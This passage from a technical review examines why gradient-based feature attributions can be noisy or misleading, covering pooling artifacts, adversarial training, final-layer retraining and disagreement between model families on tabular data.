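| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| RISE, unfiltered | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The filter helped most on ResNet50, where plain gradients improved by more than half. It doesn't change the classifier or its accuracy, so some of a classifier's apparent weakness at ranking features comes from reading its gradients badly.

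Max-pooling alone doesn't explain the ConvNeXt results. ConvNeXt shrinks its feature maps with strided convolutions, so its gains from the filter must have another source, and its plain gradient scored worse than ResNet50's. Møller and colleagues found a similar gap for plain gradients, with scores of 0.158 on ConvNeXt and 0.396 on ResNet50. Faithfulness scores from different classifiers aren't strictly comparable, but these results give no sign that removing max-pooling is enough to produce good gradients.

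Muzellec and colleagues tuned the filter's cut-off on the faithfulness score that the table reports, so it's unsurprising that the filter improves that score. They used different images for the final measurement, which rules out overfitting to particular images. Leaving the gradient unfiltered was one of the options, so the filter could never lower the average score on the tuning images. The drop for integrated gradients on ConvNeXt shows that the chosen cut-off doesn't always carry over to new images.

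Other measures give mixed results. One is μFidelity, which is computed by blanking out random sets of pixels and checking whether the output falls most for the sets with the highest total importance. For plain gradients on ResNet50, it went from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues argue that μFidelity favours fine texture. They scored meaningless maps containing one smooth blob in a random place, then scattered the blob's pixels and scored the maps again. μFidelity rose from 0.14 to 0.31.

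On the same meaningless maps, faithfulness was −0.018 for the blobs and 0.041 for the scattered pixels. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't produce a high faithfulness score, which is some evidence that the filter's gains are real.

The size of those gains depends on what replaces a missing pixel. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise as the replacement, SmoothGrad on ResNet50 improved only from 0.18 to 0.21, and integrated gradients from 0.06 to 0.07. Plain gradients still improved a lot, but only because the area under the insertion curve rose from 0.27 to 0.37. The area under the deletion curve got slightly worse, going from 0.08 to 0.09. Perhaps a filtered map adds whole patches of the object early on, which are easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels.

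### Changing how the network shrinks its feature maps

Changing how the network shrinks its feature maps can also reduce the pattern at its source. In a trained ResNet50, Herdt and colleagues replaced every strided convolution except the first with two ordinary convolutions and a smooth resizing step between them, then trained the new layers to reproduce the outputs of the old ones. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, from 76.15% to 76.05%, and the gradients at the hidden layers lost much of their checkerboard pattern.

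The faithfulness results were less encouraging. Herdt and colleagues computed maps at the hidden layers with DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity with its activity on a neutral input. On average across the ImageNet networks, the new layers improved the insertion score by 2.14% but made the deletion score 11.8% worse. They suggest that the original network relies more on some positions than on others because its strided convolutions give those positions more weight. If so, part of the checkerboard accurately describes the network, even though it has nothing to do with what is in the picture.

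*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change to B-cos networks. For any given image, a B-cos network acts like a linear model, and multiplying its weights by the pixel values gives a built-in map of each pixel's contribution. These maps often have a visible grid, which Arya and colleagues trace to aliasing. Aliasing is the false pattern that results when a network keeps only every second point of a pattern too fine for the lower resolution.

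The standard fix is to remove the finest detail before discarding points. Arya and colleagues tried two methods. BlurPool blurs the feature map first, and ASAP removes the high frequencies with a Fourier transform. They trained each type of network 15 times on two sets of chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of disease.

The table gives average results for ResNet50 versions of the networks. The "overlap" column measures how well the brightest parts of the map match the boxes, and the last column gives the share of all positive evidence that falls inside the boxes.

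| X-ray dataset | Downsampling | AUROC | Overlap with boxes | Evidence inside boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA (pneumonia) | Strided convolution | 0.877 | 4.8% | 24.0% |
| RSNA (pneumonia) | BlurPool | 0.876 | 10.4% | 19.6% |
| RSNA (pneumonia) | ASAP | 0.877 | 9.2% | 18.9% |
| VinBig (14 findings) | Strided convolution | 0.919 | 2.3% | 9.4% |
| VinBig (14 findings) | BlurPool | 0.877 | 5.4% | 9.0% |
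| VinBig (14 findings) | ASAP | 0.873 | 5.2% | 9.9% |

On the pneumonia data, all three networks also had 84.1% accuracy. Their maps clearly differed, but which were better depended on the measure. Arya and colleagues repeated the comparison with six training recipes. Overlap rose with all six, while the share of evidence inside the boxes fell with five.

The overlap calculation may explain the conflict. It rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and keeps only the pixels above 0.5. If a map has a few very bright grid points, hardly any other pixels pass that threshold, so the overlap is tiny wherever the rest of the evidence lies. Smoothing the map lets more pixels through, so some of the improvement in overlap could come from smoothness rather than from the network finding the disease more precisely. The ConvNeXt results on the pneumonia data are better evidence for the change, because both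 measures improved and accuracy hardly moved.

On the VinBig data, the network with strided convolutions had an AUROC more than four points higher than the others, but its maps overlapped with the boxes less than half as much. Someone choosing by AUROC would have picked the network with the grid in its maps.

### Other explanations for noisy maps

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argued in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass, an explanation that doesn't involve pooling. If a patch of background produces a positive value before a ReLU, the ReLU lets it through, and a gradient can later flow back to that patch. The noise builds up as the gradient passes back through more layers.

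Researchers covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixel values, so the patch carried no information about the label. A network trained on these images reached 73.1% test accuracy, compared with 74.6% for one trained on the originals. Its saliency maps still assigned importance to the patch.

The experiment shows that a gradient can highlight pixels that are useless for the task. It is weaker evidence about ordinary backgrounds, because the patch never changed during training. The network could have learned any response to changes in those pixels without making more mistakes. Training similarly didn't constrain how the DNA networks responded to inputs that don't add up to 1. A real background varies from image to image, so a network that responds to it at random should lose some accuracy.

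Kim and colleagues also took a network trained on the original images and covered up parts of its feature maps for 100 images. They found that the object mattered much more to the prediction than the background did. Yet the filters seemed to let both through about equally often, although the researchers judged this by eye and didn't quantify it.

Their remedy, RectGrad, blocks the gradient at any unit where the activation multiplied by the gradient falls below a threshold. In a retraining test on CIFAR-10 that kept the top-ranked pixels, RectGrad scored 0.338, compared with 0.446 for plain gradients and 0.444 for a random ranking (lower is better). Hooker and colleagues also found that plain gradients do no better than chance on such tests.

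Kim and colleagues' account is compatible with the pooling account. A network that lets the background through will have gradients there, and max-pooling can break those gradients up into speckle. A frequency filter would smooth the speckle but couldn't remove a broad area of irrelevant background. The CIFAR-10 network had two max-pooling layers, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

Kim and colleagues included an optional fix for max-pooling that divides the gradient in proportion to the values in the window. In the example above, the four values would receive shares of 0.36, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.04. If the second value rose to 0.91, its share would rise only to about 0.35. With this rule, RectGrad assigned less importance to the random patch than any other method they tested.

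A more general explanation is that differentiation amplifies rapid variation in any function. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) analyze this effect for several attribution methods in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Differentiating $\sin(2\pi\omega x)$ multiplies its amplitude by $2\pi\omega$, which is why the high-frequency sine terms in the earlier examples changed the gradients so much more than the outputs.

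Adding noise and averaging has the opposite effect. For the version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients, the importance of a pixel is proportional to

$$\int \omega^2\, S_f(\omega)\, e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}\, d\omega$$

where $S_f(\omega)$ is the strength of the output's variation at frequency $\omega$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the added noise. The factor $\omega^2$ comes from the gradient and boosts fast variation. The exponential comes from the noise and suppresses it. Their product is largest at $\omega = 1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi\sigma)$, so doubling the noise halves the frequency that the map emphasises. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that two noise levels can lead to contradictory rankings of the same pixels for the same classifier.

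These frequencies describe how the output varies as one pixel's value changes, while those in Muzellec and colleagues' study describe how a map varies from one pixel to the next. The two kinds of noise are therefore distinct, and a network without pooling can still have the kind that Mehrpanah and colleagues describe.

Transformers may have their own gradient patterns. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports fine texture in the gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that processes images in small square windows. The texture lines up with the window edges, though this was judged by eye and not measured.

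### Reconciling the findings on pooling

Three claims about max-pooling seem to conflict: that it helped a small network rank pixels, that large pooling windows gave DNA networks cleaner filters, and that max-pooling makes gradients noisier. The last two are based on experiments that varied the pooling, but the first is a conjecture by Cancela and colleagues about their own network.

The claims also concern different things. Cancela and colleagues ranked pixels by gradients summed over a whole training set. Koo and Eddy examined the weights of first-layer filters. Muzellec and colleagues measured the texture of each image's gradient and averaged only the strength of each frequency across images, so noise that fell in different places on different images could not cancel out.

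Summing over many images may average out the noise from max-pooling, though none of these studies tested this. Suppose the four pixels in a window are equally informative, and each is the largest in a quarter of the images. In any one image, a single pixel gets all the credit, and the ranking within the window is arbitrary. Over 1,000 images, each pixel gets the credit about 250 times, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the totals are nearly equal, as they should be for equally informative pixels.

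The pattern from a strided convolution would not average out in this way, because it falls on the same pixels every time. The larger of Cancela and colleagues' two networks had no max-pooling layers and, like other wide residual networks, shrank its feature maps with strided convolutions. A fixed grid in its summed gradients could have pushed some useful pixels down the ranking. This might help explain why the larger network did worse on Fashion-MNIST, though not why it did better in several other comparisons. Plotting the summed gradients as an image would show whether there is a grid.

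The DNA results may differ because the largest value in each pooling window stands out more. In a window of 24 positions, a filter that has learned a whole motif responds strongly where the motif is and weakly elsewhere. Max-pooling then correctly sends the whole gradient to that position, and the filter spreads it over the letters of the motif. In a photograph, a 2 × 2 window often holds four similar values, but max-pooling still sends the whole gradient to one of them. If this explanation is right, max-pooling should do the least harm when one value in each window clearly stands out, whether the input is DNA or an image.

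## How training methods change a classifier's gradients

Two networks with identical layers can have very different gradients if they are trained differently. Results from the noise-trained MNIST network and the regularised DNA networks suggested this. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial training, which tends to improve the gradients while lowering accuracy on ordinary images. In a few experiments, the gradients change while accuracy stays level.

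### How adversarial training affects the gradient

Adversarial training is a defence against small input changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes. For each training image, it searches for the small change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed image correctly. A budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change; in one common version, no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$. Researchers call networks trained this way robust and ordinary ones standard.

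When $\epsilon$ is small, the loss $L$ on the worst allowed change is roughly

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

so adversarial training acts like a penalty on the total size of the gradient. Suppose the loss has a gradient of 2 for a useful pixel and 1 for a useless one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.3. The network can save 0.1 by ignoring the useless pixel, at no cost in accuracy, while ignoring the useful one would save 0.2 but lead to more errors.

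*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) noted that adversarially trained networks have gradients that line up with edges and other features people notice, but can be less accurate on ordinary images. The link between robustness and such gradients seems to work in the other direction too. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks to have gradients that look sensible to people, and the networks became more robust. However, gradients that look sensible can still rank the pixels badly.

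### Comparing the top of a ranking with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind every gradient ranking: features with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than features with smaller ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, extends the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues by looking at both ends of the ranking. For a ranking $\mathcal{A}$, an architecture $M$ and a share $k$ of the pixels,

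$$\text{DiffROAR}_M(\mathcal{A}, k) = \text{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{top}}) - \text{PredPower}_M(\mathcal{A}_k^{\text{bot}})$$

where PredPower is the best accuracy the architecture can reach using only those pixels. To estimate it, Shah and colleagues set all other pixels to zero and trained a new network on the result.

If a new network reaches 80% accuracy with the top tenth of the pixels and 65% with the bottom tenth, DiffROAR is 15 percentage points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients are more useful than those with the largest, so the assumption fails.

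Shah and colleagues used four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10 sorts 80,000 ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR, standard training | DiffROAR, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected | Positive | Positive and much higher |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | About zero for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |
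| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a small set of pixels taken from the bottom of the standard network's ranking worked better than one taken from the top. Three other architectures gave similar but milder results. With 20% of the pixels, their standard versions scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points, while robust versions scored about 15.

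A larger budget $\epsilon$ raised DiffROAR further on all four datasets. The robust networks were less accurate than the standard ones on unaltered test images, so choosing a network by test accuracy would have meant choosing one with a worse feature ranking.

DiffROAR has some weaknesses as a guide to feature selection. Someone selecting features cares mainly about the top pixels, but a high score can mean either that those are very informative or just that the bottom ones are very uninformative. If every feature carries the same information, even a perfect ranking scores zero. The positions of the blanked pixels might also reveal the image's class. In Shah and colleagues' example images, the top pixels from robust networks often trace the shape of the object, and a new network could learn to recognise that outline.

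### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

To check the result against a known answer, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two 28 × 28 blocks, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block always contains the same kind of square pattern and carries no information about the label.

Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% test accuracy. Blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions, so both relied on the digit. Test accuracy could not have revealed that the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

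Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients for one image also highlight places where other images have their digit, which they call feature leakage. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top, and the standard networks' gradients then highlighted the digit and ignored the null block. They also ruled out leftover randomness from the initial weights, because the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

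Leakage also occurs with methods other than plain gradients. In standard networks, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all highlighted the null block. Occlusion covers patches of the image and records how the output changes, while LRP passes a class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. In the robust networks the leakage disappeared, except with LRP on a ResNet18.

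A small example shows how leakage can arise. Suppose there are ten features. In each example, one of the first five is +1 or −1, its sign is the label, and all the other features are zero. The last five are always zero. Compare these two classifiers:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} x_i \qquad\qquad r(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\text{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \text{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\big]$$

Both $s$ and $r$ classify every example correctly. For an example with $x_2 = 1$, the gradient of $s$ is 1 for all five features, so it leaks. The gradient of $r$ is 3 for $x_2$ and 0 for the other features, because features with values between −1/3 and 1/3 don't affect $r$.

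If an adversary can change each feature by up to 0.35, the budget Shah and colleagues used in an experiment on this dataset, the worst change lowers $x_2$ to 0.65 and the other four features to −0.35. This takes $s$ from 1 to −0.75, which flips the predicted label, but $r$ only falls from 2 to 0.75. So $r$ has an advantage over $s$ under adversarial training that it doesn't have under standard training.

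Shah and colleagues proved a more general version of the first half of this account. Their data consist of $d$ blocks of features, with the signal in a randomly chosen block from the first half and noise of size below $1/(10d)$ everywhere. The network is infinitely wide, with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Earlier work had proved that if gradient descent converges for such a network, it converges to a max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin of correctness over the data as large as possible. Shah and colleagues showed that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient is equally large on every block in the first half and zero on the rest.

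This is an existence result for a shallow network, so it doesn't establish that every max-margin classifier leaks, let alone every deep network. But trained networks with 10,000 hidden units did behave as predicted. Shah and colleagues could not determine which classifier adversarial training converges to. They conjecture that it is essentially $r$, and they proved that if this is true, its gradients don't leak.

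Leakage matters much less for ranking the features of a whole dataset. If we add up the absolute gradients of $s$ over many examples, the first five features tie for first place and the last five score zero, which is the correct ranking for the dataset. The same should be true of BlockMNIST, where each position holds the digit half the time. Leakage also doesn't obviously explain why some DiffROAR scores were negative rather than just close to zero.

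### What robustness costs on ImageNet

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) compared standard and robust versions of five convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet, using nine attribution methods. They scored the attribution maps partly with the pointing game, which counts a map as correct if its brightest pixel falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. The table gives the percentage of correct maps on 2,000 images per architecture that both versions classified correctly. Each cell lists the standard network first, then the robust one.

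| Architecture | ImageNet accuracy | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 → 39.8 | 76.5 → 79.9 | 64.5 → 68.3 | 88.6 → 87.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.8 → 50.9 | 76.4 → 85.8 | 92.7 → 90.9 | 93.0 → 92.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 → 56.3 | 64.5 → 86.2 | 92.0 → 92.0 | 93.2 → 92.1 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 → 66.1 | 66.2 → 86.0 | 88.4 → 88.4 | 92.0 → 92.1 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9 → 50.4 | 79.1 → 83.3 | 88.4 → 88.0 | 92.1 → 91.0 |

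Robust training lowered accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points. It improved plain gradients in all five architectures, by about 20 points in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, but barely changed Grad-CAM and RISE in most cases. Of the ten networks, the two most accurate standard ones had the worst plain gradients.

Grad-CAM and RISE located the object about equally often in both versions of most architectures. This suggests that both versions rely on the object to a similar degree, and that a standard network's low score here comes from plain gradients that are harder to read rather than from reliance on the background.

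Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that robust networks have an advantage only with gradient-based methods. This is mostly right, but there are exceptions on their second measure, which is how well a box drawn around the bright part of the map overlaps the hand-drawn box. With integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, robust AlexNet did worse than standard AlexNet (36.7% against 43.9%). RISE, which uses no gradients, did better on the robust version of every architecture, by 12 points on average.

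The RISE gain may not be a real advantage of robust networks. Nourelahi and colleagues tuned RISE separately for each network and ended up with coarser masks for the robust ones, which could produce larger bright regions that fit the boxes better. On a random sample of images, including ones the networks misclassified, the average gain disappeared. The gain for plain gradients shrank from about 10 points to 7 but held for all five architectures.

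Insertion and deletion scores don't help in choosing between standard and robust networks. For all three groups of attribution methods, the standard networks always scored better on insertion and the robust ones on deletion. Nourelahi and colleagues traced this to a difference in the networks' confidence. The standard ResNet-50 gave its predicted class an average probability of 0.89 and the robust one 0.56, so both of the robust network's curves are lower regardless of the attribution map's quality.

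Comparing attribution methods within one network avoids most of this problem. On the standard ResNet-50, plain gradients have a faithfulness score of 0.46 and RISE 0.71. On the robust one, both score 0.42. Across all the architectures, RISE is ahead by 0.11 to 0.25 on the standard networks, and plain gradients are slightly ahead on the robust ones. So whether an evaluator finds plain gradients much worse than RISE depends on which kind of network they test.

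Training can also improve the gradients without the usual loss of accuracy. AdvProp trains on both ordinary and adversarially altered images. One AdvProp ResNet-50 reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the standard network, and scored 75.6% on the pointing game with plain gradients, compared with 64.5%. The robust network's pointing-game score was still much higher, at 86.2%.

### Retraining only the last layer

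In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) changed much less. They froze all of each fully trained network except the final classification layer, then retrained that layer with one of two loss functions.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the softmax probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that these probabilities don't change if we add the same function to every logit. Gairola and colleagues built two final layers that differ only by such a shift. The two layers give identical predictions and an identical loss on every image, but their LRP maps had localisation scores of 65.7% and 11.9%.

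The alternative, binary cross-entropy, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and converts each logit $z$ into its own probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If a wrong class has a logit of 0, adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises that class's separate probability from 0.5 to 0.993, which sharply increases the binary cross-entropy loss. Training with this loss therefore penalizes the final layer for using evidence that isn't specific to a class.

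The localisation score uses a grid of pictures from different classes and is the share of a class's positive attribution that falls on that class's picture. MoCov2, BYOL and DINO are methods for training a network on unlabelled images. Each table cell gives the cross-entropy result first, then the binary cross-entropy result.

| Frozen network | Attribution method | Accuracy (%) | Localisation (%) |
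|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | LRP | 75.5 → 75.6 | 9 → 32 |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | Integrated gradients | 75.5 → 75.6 | 14 → 28 |
| ResNet-50, trained with labels | Gradient times input | 75.5 → 75.6 | 10 → 18 |
| ResNet-50, MoCov2 | LRP | 67.5 → 66.9 | 50 → 80 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | LRP | 70.1 → 69.3 | 48 → 66 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | LRP | 71.2 → 70.6 | 52 → 92 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, trained with labels | Built-in map | 72.4 → 73.7 | 15 → 87 |

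For the three networks trained without labels, cross-entropy gave slightly higher accuracy than binary cross-entropy but far worse attribution maps. Binary cross-entropy also improved the maps for vision transformers, though often only slightly. In one transformer, it raised the localisation scores of three attribution methods by 0.4, 0.7 and 15.7 points.

Multiplying the gradient by the input, the method closest to a plain gradient, benefited least reliably. On ordinary networks trained without labels, it showed no consistent improvement, and neither did Grad-CAM. Gairola and colleagues attribute the first result to noise in ordinary networks' gradients, which a new final layer can't remove. Some of the gains elsewhere might be possible without retraining, because explaining the difference between two logits would remove the shift they share.

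Gairola and colleagues also replaced the final layer with a small network of two or three layers. When they built it from B-cos layers, accuracy and localisation usually rose together. With DINO and integrated gradients, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.1% and localisation from 70% to 89%. With conventional layers, accuracy also rose, but localisation on ImageNet often fell, so the gain in accuracy was a poor guide to whether localisation would improve.

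### Whether a robust network's gradients answer the right question

A serious objection to explaining a standard network with a robust network's gradients is that the two are different models. If a bank uses a standard network to reject loan applicants, clean gradients from a robust network explain decisions the bank never made. The two networks may agree on every label, as on BlockMNIST, and still respond differently to small changes to the input.

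The standard network's leaky gradients may also accurately describe how the network behaves. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these gradients reflect counterfactual changes, meaning the score would change if the null block started to look like a digit. This does not show that the network based its current prediction on the null block.

Adversarial training makes gradient maps more stable, meaning that they change less when the image changes slightly, but stability doesn't make a map a correct explanation. As Shah and colleagues note, a map that is the same for every image is perfectly stable and explains nothing. If a network is unstable, a correct explanation of it must be unstable too. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes a similar point about maps that stay fixed on a misleading region. The same caution applies to the finding by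 Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, that ordinary training can make attributions harder to manipulate with almost no extra computation, though often not in networks with standard attention.

The objection matters much less to someone who wants to rank the features of the data and can choose the model. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a theoretical reason to choose a robust one. It divides an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which is independent of the label, and argues that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true class probabilities, lie entirely on the signal. The gradients of robust networks seem to come closer to this. When the letter "A" was added to MNIST digits as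 a distractor, both a standard and a robust network were less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, but the difference was much larger for the robust network.

The argument fails when the data contain suppressors. In the earlier example with $x_1 = y + d$ and $x_2 = d$, the second feature counts as a distractor, but the ideal classifier has an equally large gradient for both features. The result holds only if the distractor is unrelated to both the signal and the label. Adversarial training may not stop a network from using suppressors, because ignoring them would reduce its accuracy.

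More robustness isn't always better. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robustness and compared their gradients with those of an image-generating model, which estimate how to make an image more typical of its class. The similarity peaked and then fell as robustness increased, and accuracy dropped steeply in very robust networks. Shah and colleagues saw no such peak in DiffROAR, perhaps because they stopped at smaller perturbation budgets or because the two measures capture different things.

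The lost accuracy also matters for feature ranking. A robust ResNet-50 whose accuracy is 20 points lower probably doesn't use some pixels, or patterns of pixels, that carry information about the label. Its ranking may put strong features in a sensible order but miss weak ones. Something similar may happen inside language models. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an adversarially trained model needed 63 internal features to account for 90% of the attribution on one task, compared with 90 for the standard model, but it also performed the task less strongly.

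## Feature rankings from different model families with similar accuracy

Feature rankings can change while accuracy stays about the same, whether we change a network's training method or switch to a different model family. For example, a decision tree and a linear model may give the same labels to most test examples but rank the features differently.

Two models with similar accuracy can produce different feature rankings for two reasons. First, the models may use different features. If a table gives each person's height in both centimetres and inches, one model may use the centimetres and another the inches, so correct explanations of the two will name different columns. Second, the attribution method may fail on one of the models and credit a column that the model does not use.

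An experimenter can't tell which of these has happened from the rankings alone, without knowing what each model relies on. One way to find out is to change the values in a column and check whether the model's output changes. Three groups of studies, on tabular data, time series and chest X-rays, differ in how far they can answer this question.

### Trees, linear models and neural networks on tables

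Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 datasets from areas such as medicine, credit and criminal justice. ("Hypothesis class" means model family.) Four combine many decision trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, while a random forest averages the predictions of trees built separately. The fifth is logistic regression, a linear model. The tree models averaged 81.8% to 82.7% test accuracy, and logistic regression averaged 79.2%.

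The study kept only the test examples to which all five models gave the same label, on average 68.3% of the total. The models could still give different probabilities for these examples, and all five could be wrong. For each example, Thackshanaramana estimated Shapley values for every model and compared each pair of models using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

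Over 93,510 comparisons, two tree models had an average correlation of 0.676, while a tree model and logistic regression had 0.415. In 35.4% of all comparisons the correlation was below 0.5, the paper's threshold for substantial disagreement. A separate comparison added neural networks:

| Comparison | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
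| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The neural networks' feature rankings agreed with each other barely more than rankings from different model families did. This fits the earlier finding that retrained copies of one network can disagree, and it means the paper's title is too strong for neural networks.

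The paper's main evidence for the role of model family is a control experiment in which two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed should produce the same model. A better baseline is the correlation of 0.676 between different tree algorithms, which were also trained on the same data. Using it reduces the gap from 0.631 to 0.261, which is still substantial.

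The disagreement often affects the features that people look at first. In 76.8% of comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed. In the Adult dataset, which is used to predict whether someone has a high income, XGBoost's top features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. The "relationship" column includes the values "husband" and "wife", so it also reveals most married people's sex. The two models may therefore be using some of the same information through different columns.

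### Why trees and linear models can disagree

Thackshanaramana also argues that more data won't close the gap if the data contain an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\varphi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight and $\bar{x}_j$ is its average. No other feature appears in the formula. A tree can split on one feature and then on another, so the credit it gives to one can depend on the other.

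Suppose four independent features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and compare these two scores:

$$T(x) = 5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 4x_3x_4 \qquad\qquad L(x) = 5x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

A decision tree can represent $T$ exactly, and $L$ is the best linear approximation to it. The first term always outweighs the rest, so both scores have the same sign and give every input the same label. The Shapley values of $x_1$ to $x_4$ for $L$ have sizes 5, 0.5, 0 and 0. For $T$ they are 5, 0.5, 2 and 2, because $x_3$ and $x_4$ share the credit for their interaction equally. So $x_2$ comes second for the linear model and last for the tree. Both rankings are correct because the two models compute their scores differently.

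The proof does not fully support the formal theorem. The paper treats two models as equivalent if their labels match, and the full proof that tree models come to agree relies only on this equivalence. The same reasoning would imply that a tree and a linear model with matching labels also agree, which contradicts the theorem. The example above avoids this problem because it explains scores instead of labels, but two trees with matching labels are then not guaranteed to agree.

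The paper is also wrong to state that the gap disappears if there are no interactions, since a tree can fit a curved effect that a linear model can't. If a disease is more common at both very low and very high blood pressure, a linear model may give blood pressure almost no weight, while a tree ranks it first.

Attribution errors could also contribute to the measured gap, because the study estimated Shapley values with TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME, which explains any model by fitting a simple linear model around each example. The correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between trees and logistic regression, a gap of only 0.078. The paper attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations. This is plausible, but using the same method for every model may also have reduced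 the gap.

Part of the disagreement may also involve features that hardly matter. The share of comparisons below 0.5 was 12.3% on a dataset with four features and 61.4% on one with 856. The paper attributes the difference to interactions, but hundreds of the 856 features probably have scores near zero, and the order among them may be close to arbitrary.

The study shows that the rankings differ, and the theory gives good reason to expect that some of the difference comes from the models themselves. The study can't show how much, because Thackshanaramana didn't test whether changing the top-ranked features altered each model's output. The datasets also have no ground-truth features, so the results don't show which model family ranks features better.

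### A score for agreement between models

The same paper proposes a reliability score for individual predictions. If $k$ models give an example the same label, the score is their average rank correlation over all pairs:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho_{ij}(x)$$

Thackshanaramana suggests reporting an explanation with confidence if $R$ is above 0.7, treating it as tentative if $R$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, and not relying on any single explanation if $R$ is below 0.5. In a test where $R$ was computed from four models, a fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when $R$ was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same datasets as this test, so they may work less well elsewhere.

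The score also depends on which models someone includes. Suppose tree models have correlations of 0.9 with each other and 0.3 with a linear model. With four trees and one linear model, $R$ is 0.66. With nine trees and one linear model, it is 0.78, which counts as reliable, although the linear model's correlation with the trees is still 0.3. As with averaged gradient maps, rankings can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all place the same suppressor near the top.

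Two feature rankings can also score as similar overall when their top features differ. The paper gives an example from COMPAS, a set of records used to study predictions of reoffending. For one defendant whom both models classified as high-risk, the top feature was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression. The paper reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two explanations, but the feature weights it lists give roughly 0.7. By that figure the rankings are fairly similar, even though the main reason given to the defendant would depend on which model was used.

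### Time series with planted signals

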